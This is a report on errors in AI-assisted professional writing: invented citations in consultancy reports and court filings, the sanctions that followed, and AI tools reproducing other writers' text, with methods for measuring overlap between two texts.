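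GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* also found that the report contradicted itself. The executive summary valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and estimated that customers leave 30% to 50% of them unused. Page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half go unused, the total would be at least $400 billion. The reference table cited a *Forbes* article for the first claim and a McKinsey report for the second, but neither source exists.

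A writer who had read even one real source for the figure would probably have noticed the clash. The report also stated twice that 72% of loyalty programmes had suffered theft or fraud, citing a different company each time. That statistic seems to have come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, which the report did not credit.

GPTZero has since reported faulty references in four PwC reports and, in November 2026, in Accenture's publications. Together with Deloitte, EY and KPMG, the firms affected now include all of the "big four" accounting and consulting networks and one of their largest rivals in consulting. GPTZero looks for errors at well-known firms, so its findings do not show that these firms are worse than smaller ones.

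### How far to trust GPTZero

GPTZero ends each of its investigations by inviting readers to try the citation checker it sells. It told consultants that the tool would have saved Deloitte about $5,000 per false citation, a figure it got by dividing the refund by the number of false references. The company also has an interest in defining the problem broadly. In 2026 one of its engineers coined the term "vibe citing" for accidentally creating fake references through hallucination. The term covers everything from an invented book to a real article with a paraphrased title, so a report with many paraphrased titles can look as bad as one with many invented sources.

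The central findings can still be checked without trusting GPTZero, which publishes each reference with the reason for its verdict, so anyone can search for the title. The *Financial Times* verified some of the findings. In the Australian case, the only one where a client also published a full check, the client department had marked every footnote that GPTZero called an invention. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence because the department's list was already online when GPTZero ran its scan.

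Other parts of GPTZero's evidence are weaker. Several of the EY verdicts rest mainly on a web address that no longer loads, and GPTZero concedes in at least one entry that the article may once have existed. Rao and colleagues, in their study of invented web addresses, counted an address as invented only if the Wayback Machine also had no copy. GPTZero's statements that a passage is "likely AI-generated" come from its own AI detector, and such tools can be wrong. The company estimates that its citation checker catches 99 of every 100 false references, but admits that it wrongly flags sound references more often than it misses false ones, because it marks anything it can't find online.

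GPTZero automatically scans public reports from major firms and writes up the bad ones, so its investigations can't give an error rate for consulting either.

### Does the substance survive?

Firms have defended their reports by saying that the errors did not affect the substance. Deloitte Australia wrote that its corrections "in no way impact or affect the substantive content" of the report, and Deloitte Canada said that its citation errors did not affect the findings. The Australian department also told Accounting Times that the substance of the review was intact and the recommendations had not changed. Rishniw, however, had privately written to Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations".

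The defence has some merit, because much of the Australian review rested on the system's code, interviews with staff and internal documents. A citation to a fictitious book by a law professor doesn't change whether the software stops payments when the law does not allow it. The Newfoundland health department similarly argues that the lasting value of its report is a model for forecasting how many health workers the province will need, which the false citations did not affect.

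But the Australian report also contained legal and policy argument, which the references were meant to support. It cited an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a recommendation to build the system from flexible modules. The *Financial Review*'s reporter objected that Carney's article argued against rigid conditions on welfare. Deloitte answered that the conflict was "largely academic" and "misguided", since modules would allow more human judgement in individual cases. That may well be right, but it is Deloitte's own reasoning, and readers of the original report would have thought it came from Carney.

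Deloitte's early assurances also proved wrong. It told the department on 22 August that the errors were limited to footnotes and references, but by 26 September it had rewritten its summary of the *Amato* case in the body of the report. In both letters, Deloitte judged the importance of its own errors.

The defence also has a problem, because a source that can be removed without changing the paragraph was not supporting it in the first place. Deloitte could replace six citations of a non-existent book with a reference to one chapter, apparently because nothing in the argument depended on the book's contents. A client who pays for evidence-based advice has some reason to object to such footnotes even when the advice is sound.

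The best test of a false reference is to remove it and see what still supports the claim. The Newfoundland plan's statement that the pandemic increased respiratory therapists' workload holds up, because few people would dispute it. Its claim that retention bonuses pay for themselves is harder to defend. The claim may be true, but the province was deciding how to spend money on recruitment, and the study cited for the savings never took place. Many of the case studies in KPMG's report fail the test, because they are meant to show companies using AI agents and their sources don't show this. EY's report loses the basis for its headline figure.

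### How the errors spread

Some of the EY report's errors came from earlier sources. Six months before the report appeared, a blog post on the British site Financial IT claimed that more than $200 billion in loyalty points sit idle every year, and listed a non-existent McKinsey report as a source. GPTZero found the same McKinsey title, word for word, in EY's reference table. It is unclear whether an EY employee or a research tool picked up the false reference, but EY is a much more respected publisher than the site where it had first appeared.

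The *Canberra Times* referred to the EY report in an article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long companies take on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on the report. These are single conversations that GPTZero chose to show, so they do not establish how often chatbots use the report, but they do show that another consultant's research tool might draw on it. This is more likely than it would be for an obscure blog, because large firms' websites rank well in search.

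Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and some of the coverage repeated its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG attributed the figure to its own research. Its *CEO Outlook*, published the same month, gave 71% for what looks like the same question. GPTZero acknowledges that there may be an innocent explanation, but a journalist quoting the 55% would have had no reason to look for the other number.

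Published corrections can make false references harder to detect. When GPTZero ran its checker on the Australian report, the checker passed the false Carney reference as genuine because it had found the title online, in the government's list of Deloitte's errors.

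## Court filings with invented cases

Law has the best record of errors in AI-drafted writing because opposing lawyers and judges have reason to check the cases cited in court filings. Lawyers in the United States and England argue from earlier decisions, and there is usually a lawyer on the other side with good reason to check that each decision exists and supports the argument. The judge needs to read a decision before relying on it, and a judge who finds an invented one will often describe it in a public ruling. Few readers of a consultant's report gain anything by looking up its sources. Even in law, the record omits invented cases that nobody looked up.

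American citations also make the first check quick because they give the volume and page. The reference 995 F.2d 348 means page 348 of volume 995 in the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes federal appeals court decisions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation that places *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* on that page, which actually contains *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

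### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became famous through an injury claim against the airline Avianca in New York. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, one of the plaintiff's lawyers described the case to ChatGPT and asked for supporting authority, as Paykin (2026) recounts in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* The lawyers said that their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. ChatGPT returned at least six invented decisions, with names such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which included quotations and citations of their own.

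The plaintiff's lawyers filed the brief without finding the decisions anywhere outside ChatGPT. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find them. When asked for copies, the plaintiff's lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written.

On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion. Castel found bad faith because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them. Damien Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, that the penalty was not only for the original mistake.

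Later that year, a taxpayer representing herself submitted nine invented decisions to a British tax tribunal. The tax authority searched the tribunal's records for the party names, first in the stated year and then in several years on either side, and the tribunal then did its own search. The false cases made no difference to the outcome, but *False citations* (Aronsson-Storrier and Hart, 2024) reports the tribunal's complaint that the cases had used up time and public money that other people's appeals needed.

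### Counting the cases

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's database includes a case if a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Many of the cases ended in a warning, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were punished.

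Most entries involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026, of which 885 came from self-represented people and 587 involved lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 entries worldwide involve lawyers.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites an estimate that about three quarters of civil cases in American state courts have at least one self-represented party. These litigants rarely have access to commercial legal databases, and some do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. They use a model in place of a professional, whereas the lawyers' entries record failures in work that clients had hired them to do.

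The number of new cases appears to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. But the recent totals are incomplete, because decisions can be slow to reach the database. On 19 October Demir found 1,264 entries for 2026 so far, and five weeks later there were 1,273 for the first three quarters alone.

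The number of entries involving American lawyers shows no clear decline. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 256 between January and 27 July 2026. Vaquill's count for the year had reached 361 by 12 October, a slightly faster pace than before, although the two counts may define a lawyer's case slightly differently.

These numbers are tiny compared with the volume of litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the American entries with the roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that this leaves out errors nobody caught. Many of the 40 million cases probably ended without a brief that cited anything, so the rate among AI-drafted briefs must be higher, but nobody knows by how much.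 Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", although he has built a citation checker and would have an interest in making the problem sound bigger.

### The Ayinde ruling in England

In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two sets of false citations in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In the first, a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using a chatbot, and the judges did not accept her account of where the cases came from.

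The second involved an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank. Of the 45 cases cited for the claimant, 18 did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, concluded that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings. The court instead referred both lawyers to their regulators. Sharp also wrote that guidance alone was not enough and called on the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical steps.

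False citations have continued to reach British courts. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 confirmed and suspected cases by 28 October 2026. A few days later, *The Guardian* reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so a lawyer can pick up an invented case without deciding to use AI.

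### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Another firm in the case, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed errors in the motion. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan's restructuring group, wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations. The letter (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) lists corrections to 21 paragraphs.

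Many of the corrections change a page number, a volume or a year. Others replace quoted text. For example, the motion quoted a real 2023 decision, *In re Team Systems International*, as describing conduct that "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version instead quotes the phrases "cause for concern" and "may move or conceal assets".

Dietderich attributed some of the errors to AI and others to manual mistakes, without saying which were which or naming the tool. The firm also found mistakes in its other filings in the case, but did not believe AI had caused them. Two of these were wrong subtitles for real reports, one from the United Nations human rights office and one from Amnesty International. Language models often make this kind of mistake, though people do too.

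The firm already required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI. The modules teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything" and describe what has happened to lawyers who did not. The firm also has a process for reviewing citations, whether or not a lawyer used AI. The writer ignored the AI rules and the reviewers missed the errors, so they reached the judge. The motion's urgency may have contributed, although Dietderich did not offer it as an excuse.

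### Errors from specialist legal tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that retrieve real cases before answering, and some companies advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several in a preregistered study published in 2025. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to Demir, whereas an earlier study had found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models.

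The best of the specialist tools, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately, according to ACCC (2026), an association of insurance lawyers. The other 35% included incomplete answers and refusals as well as hallucinations. These rates can't be compared with the much lower rates Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT, because Magesh's team also counted answers that cited a real case for a claim the case did not support.

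The products and their marketing have changed since that test. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin compared vendors' past and present claims and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

In a newer test, Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, had models write whole briefs using real court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that higher courts had set aside. Harvey did not measure how often research tools give false answers, so its results do not update the 17% to 33% figure.

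Court rulings now also involve specialist legal tools. Demir reports that on 2 October 2026 a federal court in New York issued an order in *Mercante v. Tarzia* about filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Westlaw is one of the two main commercial databases of American law. In April the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had dealt with a lawyer who used Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

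Some lawyers misunderstand the tools they use. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how invented authorities got into eight filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm. The lawyer who used the tool believed that it checked its own citations and that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription, but it had no such connection.

Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers. About 57 of these 117 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product for lawyers, so a firm cannot solve the problem just by banning ChatGPT. It is impossible to tell from these counts which is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each.

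Many of the recorded errors involve real cases that are described falsely. On 19 October, 933 of the database's 2,203 entries involved a real authority that did not support the writer's point, according to Demir. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often involves false quotations and misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

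### Rules on verification

Lawyers already had to check their citations before ChatGPT existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents. In 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 added that managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and that the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

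Several states are making the duty more specific:

- California has required its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, including its false output, since September 2025. The State Bar has also proposed that its rule on honesty towards courts should oblige lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Public comment closed on 6 August 2026, and Demir lists the proposal as not yet adopted in October.
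- Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should thereby represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The state's Supreme Court gave the change preliminary approval on 26 June 2026, and Demir still describes it as a proposal in October.
- Florida has gone further and amended its court rules, so that filers must verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

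Individual judges have their own requirements. Since October 2025, Judge Vernon Broderick in Manhattan has required parties to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a filing and to certify that they have checked it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule for all its cases but decided against it. The draft would have made filers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the text (eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026)).

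The main objection to new rules is that they repeat old ones, and Clio argues that lawyers simply need to follow the rules they have. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion gives this some support, since its writers broke a clear written policy and a second promise might not have helped. The case for a specific rule is stronger for people without lawyers, who may not know that chatbots invent cases and could learn it from the form they sign. Disclosing AI use would not help a judge much in deciding whether the citations are sound, and a disclosure rule would not catch a lawyer who took a case from a search engine's AI answer without realising that AI had written it. The Texas proposal instead takes the form of a promise that the citations are accurate, which applies whatever tool the writer used.

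### What sanctions have changed

Most American courts that find hallucinated material do not fine anyone. Langham's figures from the database cover both lawyers and people representing themselves.

| American entries in the database | 2025 | 2026 to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented people | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| With a referral to disciplinary authorities | 59 | 21 |

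The figures do not show that courts are getting harsher overall, although Langham concludes that judges have run out of patience. The share of entries with a monetary sanction fell from 19% to 9%, but some of the 2026 cases were probably unfinished, because judges often order a lawyer to explain the error before deciding on a penalty.

When courts make lawyers pay, the amounts are usually small. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 for American lawyers, including awards of the other side's legal costs, and a maximum of $110,204 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Suspension can harm a lawyer more than a fine. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. Similar conduct can be treated very differently. According to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, a majority of the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer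 to take care over what a dissenting judge called an "astonishing number" of false citations.

Sanctions have given lawyers a strong reason to admit to citing invented cases. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure appeal, the bank's lawyers spotted six invented cases in the opening brief. The opposing lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and kept citing others, until the appeal papers contained 23 invented cases (NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*). The court fined the lawyer $5,000 in January 2026.

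It is harder to show that sanctions prevent the errors. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. Many more lawyers were using AI by then, so fear of a fine may still have led some to check their work, but the publicity around *Mata* clearly did not stop the rest. Judges quoted by Liu and colleagues have written that lighter penalties failed to deter. Charlotin attributes the recent fall to better technology, not fear of punishment.

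A fine also does little for the people who had to find the error. The judge loses time, and the opposing side pays lawyers to search for cases that don't exist, recovering that money only if the court awards costs. The firm's own clients may miss out on real arguments that their lawyers never looked for, and may then have claims against the firm.

A lawyer who promptly corrects a filing may still leave errors in it. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

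## How a draft comes to contain someone else's text

A language model can bring another writer's text into a draft in three ways. The model may have memorised the text during training, the tool may have fetched it from a web page, or the user may have pasted it in and asked for a rewrite. A user who pastes in an article knows there is a source. A tool that fetches a page may or may not show a link to it, and a memorised passage appears with no sign of where it came from.

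### Passages the model has memorised

Language models are trained to predict the next token of a text. When the same passage appears on many web pages, as a software licence or a popular encyclopedia article does, the most probable continuation of its opening is the rest of the passage. Suppose a copywriter asks for a short guide to microwave ovens for a retailer's website. If a sentence in the answer begins like a widely copied page, the model may continue with that page's wording. The copywriter sees fluent prose with no link or quotation marks, changes the introduction, and sends the rest to the client as new work.

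Most early research on memorisation measured how much training text an attacker could extract from a model. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary requests instead in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 prompts covering 15 tasks, including travel blogs, news stories, tutorials, film reviews and recommendation letters. The companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers compared the answers with a 10-terabyte copy of the public web up to March 2022. They counted text as reproduced if at least 50 consecutive characters, about eight words, matched exactly.

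On average, such stretches made up 7% to 15% of a model's text. Google's Gemini models had the lowest rate and Claude 3 Opus the highest. Many of the matches were stock phrases that any writer might use, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were more distinctive, like GPT-4o's phrase about the frequency of microwaves, which appears on only a handful of pages.

Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. At that rate, a publisher producing ten articles a day would publish a copied passage of at least 1,000 characters, on average, once in just under three years.

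The amount of overlap with text on the web depended more on the kind of writing than on the choice of model. Explanatory writing overlapped 3 to 10 times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia entries had an average overlap of over 27%. Models also tended to copy code, which appeared in most of the longest matches. Claude 3 Haiku copied 1,024 characters of server code into a tutorial, and one answer by Claude 3 Opus shared a stretch of 1,170 characters with a Wikipedia page on black holes. News stories about events from before the end of the model's training data had almost twice as much overlap as stories about later events, which suggests that the overlap came from memorisation as well as journalistic cliché. How-to guides and product explainers are therefore riskier to outsource than opinion columns.

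People writing short stories and explanations reproduced less existing text than the models did, and the typical human text had no match. Film reviews were an exception because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of 135 human reviews that consisted almost entirely of existing text, Aerni and colleagues found that 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied other websites.

Telling the models not to reproduce existing text reduced the average overlap from about 16% to 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 models and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Even so, they sometimes reproduced 600 to 700 characters in a row.

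These models are now two years out of date, and a copy of the web only approximates their training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, avoided this approximation by testing three open models whose complete training text is public. They counted how often a model's output contained at least 50 consecutive tokens, roughly 150 to 200 characters, from that text. The ranges in the table cover different combinations of model and training collection.

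| What the researchers gave the model | Outputs with 50 or more tokens in a row from the training text |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Sentences close in subject to the training text | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9% to 41.4% |

The highest figures come from models given no prompt, which tend to produce licences, code and page templates. No client would use a model this way, so the middle rows matter more for professional writing. Prompts closer to the training text produced more copying, although much of it was boilerplate, such as the open-access licence notice that often followed a sentence from an academic article.

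Barmina and colleagues tested models before the further training that turns them into chatbots, and that training could raise or lower the rates. They also did not test prompts that name a document's title, author or topic, as a request for a book review would.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives some evidence about newer commercial models. In the study, GPT models, including GPT-6 Sol, wrote research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The longest runs of words that the new papers shared with the originals were mostly entries in the reference list, which any paper on the subject might include.

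*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes deliberately extracting two whole novels still in copyright, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows how much text a model can store, but an ordinary request for an article is very unlikely to produce anything similar.

### Pages the tool has fetched

When a tool uses retrieval, the model is more likely to reuse wording from the pages the tool has fetched. It may copy a sentence or change only a few words. The writer reads the result as a new draft, and the editor sees only what the writer submits.

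Copying from the input can make a language model more accurate. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) starts from the idea that answers which copy more of the supplied text contain fewer false statements, and trains a model to prefer such answers. A customer asking about a shop's returns policy would benefit from a model that sticks to the shop's wording, but a critic who signs a review needs one that doesn't copy the wording of its sources.

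The best-known case is Alex Preston's review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea set in Italy. The review ran in *The New York Times* on 6 January 2026, and parts of it closely match Christobel Kent's review of the same book, which *The Guardian* had published in August 2025. Graphic Online's *New York Times drops freelance journalist who used AI*, a reprint of *The Guardian*'s report, compares the two texts. Kent's "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" appears in Preston's review with an added comma. Kent calls the novel "a song of love to a country of contradictions", and Preston calls it "a love song to a country of contradictions". Both describe the country as battered, divided, misguided and miraculous, and both end with circuses on wasteland.

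On 30 March, after the reader's tip and Preston's admission, the *Times* told *The Guardian* about the overlap and added an editors' note that linked to Kent's review. The *Times* found no problems in Preston's earlier reviews for the paper, and he said he had not used AI for them.

Preston told TheWrap that he had used an "A.I. editing tool improperly on a draft I had written". He said he had failed to notice the language it added. Neither he nor the *Times* named the tool in their statements or explained how it got Kent's text. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* infers that the tool searched the web, probably without Preston realising that it could.

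The timing makes this plausible. Kent's review was less than six months old, so many models would have finished training before it appeared, and a model is unlikely to memorise a single newspaper article anyway. Preston could also have pasted the review in himself, but that would contradict his account.

The copied language included the closing judgement of the novel, the part of a review that a newspaper most needs from its critic. Preston had read the book and should have been able to tell whether that judgement was his own. An editor at the *Times* had less evidence, because the wording had changed enough that an exact search for either of Preston's closing sentences would not have found Kent's.

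Even search tools that show their sources can make copying hard to see. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) uses the term "semi-plagiarism" for answers that list sources without making clear which source supports which part. Google's AI Overviews, for example, places links at the end of a passage. A writer who copies the passage into a draft can easily leave the links behind, and the client then receives other people's reporting without credit.

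### Articles the user has pasted in

Nota sells AI tools that write summaries, headlines and article drafts for newsrooms. In September 2025 it launched Nota News, 11 local news sites in English and Spanish for American counties that it said lacked coverage. The sites were supposed to draw on public material such as press releases and recordings of council meetings. Poynter (2026), a non-profit that supports journalism, found more than 70 stories on the sites that used the work of at least 53 journalists at 29 outlets without credit. They also had more than 30 copied images.

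Jorge Rodríguez, one of two part-time editors who ran the sites, said he often searched Google for the county he was covering and picked a result, which could be a local newspaper's article. He put the article through Nota's tools, looked over the output and published it under his own name. The Spanish version came from Google Translate. The published stories were near-copies of the originals.

The goal was 10 to 15 stories a day. Dulce Ramos, who worked on the sites until December and used only official websites, public images and recordings of meetings, produced 10 to 15 a week. Nota's chief executive, Josh Brandau, told *The Wall Street Journal* that a story cost less than $10 to produce. By the end Rodríguez was earning $30 an hour, so $10 would have paid for 20 minutes of his time. Tom Lappas, who publishes the *Henrico Citizen* in Virginia, one of the copied papers, told Poynter that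 a properly reported article can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

Rewriting also added errors. Some stories put quotation marks around paraphrases, or around sentences that were not quotations in the original. In March 2026 one site reported that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care, though the bill had passed two years earlier. The tool had apparently reworked a television station's February 2024 story without its date. Another article shortened the artist Georgia O'Keeffe's name to "Ga. O'Keeffe", as if her first name were the state.

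Rewritten news also tends to lose names. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that a language model left out 25.4% of the people, places and organisations named in news agency articles, while journalists adapting agency copy left out 11.8%. In Nota's case, the missing names usually included the outlet that did the reporting.

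Brandau and Rodríguez disagree about who was at fault. Before the sites closed, Brandau had said that every story was "fact-checked and written by our editorial staff", according to Axios' *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found*. Afterwards he told Poynter that the problem was a "failure of contractor journalists to follow our editorial standards". Rodríguez apologised and accepted responsibility, but said Nota had no written rules and no editor checked his work. He said nobody had told him not to use local news stories, and he could not have met the quota through ordinary reporting. When he asked early on how to credit photographs, he was told not to worry about it.

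Brandau has some grounds for calling this a human failure, since a person chose the articles. But 41 of the stories carried the byline of Nota's editorial director, so it is difficult to blame one careless contractor. The quota and the budget also left little time for anything except rewriting. Nota's press release had listed all 11 web addresses, although Brandau described the sites as experiments the public was never meant to see.

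Some of the copied outlets were paying Nota for its tools, including stations owned by the broadcaster Nexstar, which had a $600,000 deal with the company. *The Boston Globe*, which used Nota for headlines and search optimisation and had no part in the sites, told its staff to stop using the product and moved to end its contract. *The Boston Globe ends its use of the AI tool Nota* (Kennedy, 2026) reproduces the statement.

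In a similar case, the *Daily Express* denied that AI was involved. On 12 October 2025 *The Telegraph* published Daniel Puddicombe's 1,300-word feature about a Mexican railway run by marines, and six days later the *Express* ran a 715-word version under another reporter's name, according to The Freelance's *Latest threat to copyright is 'AI' rewrites*. Puddicombe, who believes he is the only non-Mexican journalist to have travelled on the line, told Brooker (2025), in *Express offers compensation after freelances say work was stolen*, that the rewrite was full of errors and its main picture showed the wrong train.

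The AI detector Pangram classed the *Express* version as machine-written. The newspaper blamed "human error, rather than the use of AI tools" and offered Puddicombe £100, less than a third of his original fee, which he refused. Pangram's result does not prove how the text was written, but the text resembles his article either way. Reach, which owns the *Express*, uses AI to rewrite articles for its own sites, though Brooker understands that using it on other publishers' work breaks the newspaper's rules.

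How much a tool changes the text it receives also depends on the model. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) gave models sets of reviews by particular authors to imitate, then counted the output sentences that exactly matched the supplied ones. GPT-5.2 reused two or three, Claude Opus 11 to 17, and Gemini 3 Pro 690 to 743, depending on the prompt. The original reviews shared 58 exact sentences with one another. A copywriter who uploads a rival's advertisements and asks for something in the same style could therefore get new text from one model and the rival's sentences from another.

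### Measuring overlap between two texts

A common way to compare two texts is to count the sequences of words that they share. Let Sₙ(A) be the set of all different sequences of n consecutive words in text A, and Sₙ(B) the same for text B. The overlap is the share of these sequences that the two texts have in common:

overlapₙ(A, B) = |Sₙ(A) ∩ Sₙ(B)| / |Sₙ(A) ∪ Sₙ(B)|

The score is the number of sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. Identical texts score 100%.

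Suppose a local paper writes, "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library in June." A tool rewrites this as, "On Tuesday councillors voted to shut the Elm Street library from June." The second sentence keeps the facts and most of the words, but the overlap score depends heavily on n, the number of consecutive words compared.

| Words in each sequence (n) | Sequences in both | Sequences in either | Overlap |
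|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 19 | 11% |
| 5 | 0 | 17 | 0% |

At n = 3 the only matches are "the Elm Street" and "Elm Street library". At n = 5 there are none, because every run of five words includes a change. In a longer text, replacing every fifth word would also remove every five-word match while leaving 80% of the original words in place. Cutting text also lowers the score. Even if the *Express* had copied 715 consecutive words of Puddicombe's 1,300, the overlap would have been only about 55%.

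Kent's and Preston's descriptions of Italy are a real case of the same problem. *The Guardian* set the two passages, of 35 and 30 words, side by side, and anyone who reads them together can see the resemblance. Of the 54 five-word sequences they contain, three appear in both, an overlap of about 6%, and the longest run they share is six words. The test that Aerni and colleagues used would find nothing, because no identical stretch reaches 50 characters.

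Matching shorter word sequences catches more near-copies but also more coincidences, because writers on the same subject share many short phrases. Low scores are ambiguous too, because a fair summary of an article's facts and a disguised copy of the article can get similar scores. *Project Alexandria* (2025) used models to restate the facts of scientific texts without their wording, as a way around copyright restrictions. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the restatements shared under 3% of five-word sequences with the originals.

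*CopyBench* (2024) measures how much text a model's story shares with a copyrighted book, and also counts the events and characters they have in common. Most outputs scored low, but a few were very similar to the books, so the paper reports how many outputs pass a threshold instead of relying on the average. A publisher checking a year of articles should do the same, because one copied article may barely change the average.

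Any comparison also requires the right source. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), a study of plagiarism in AI-written research proposals, divides detection into finding papers that the proposal may have copied and then judging whether they are too similar. Puddicombe learned of the rewrites through a Google Alert for his name, probably because a second *Express* article based on his work did mention him.

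When people find the source of a near-copy, shared details are often better evidence of copying than similar wording. Some of Nota's stories repeated mistakes from the originals. Its story about Utah's day care bill included quotations that only the television reporter, Daniel Woodruff, had obtained. Another, about a fight between students, stated that "The Star" was not naming them, although the story did not mention *The Kansas City Star* anywhere else.

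## False accusations of plagiarism and of machine authorship

An editor who suspects copying can compare the draft with the older text, but some accusations come without a text to compare. A client may ask a chatbot whether a writer copied an article or had a machine write it, and believe the answer, or may run the article through an AI detector and treat the score as proof. An honest writer then has to answer an accusation made without evidence.

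### Asking a chatbot who wrote a text

A chatbot can't look up whether it wrote something. The model doesn't keep a copy of the text it generates. Some chatbots can search a user's earlier conversations, but the client's account doesn't contain the writer's conversations. When asked "Did you write this?", the model generates a likely reply, as it does for any other question. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's responses to this question "are random and have no basis in fact".

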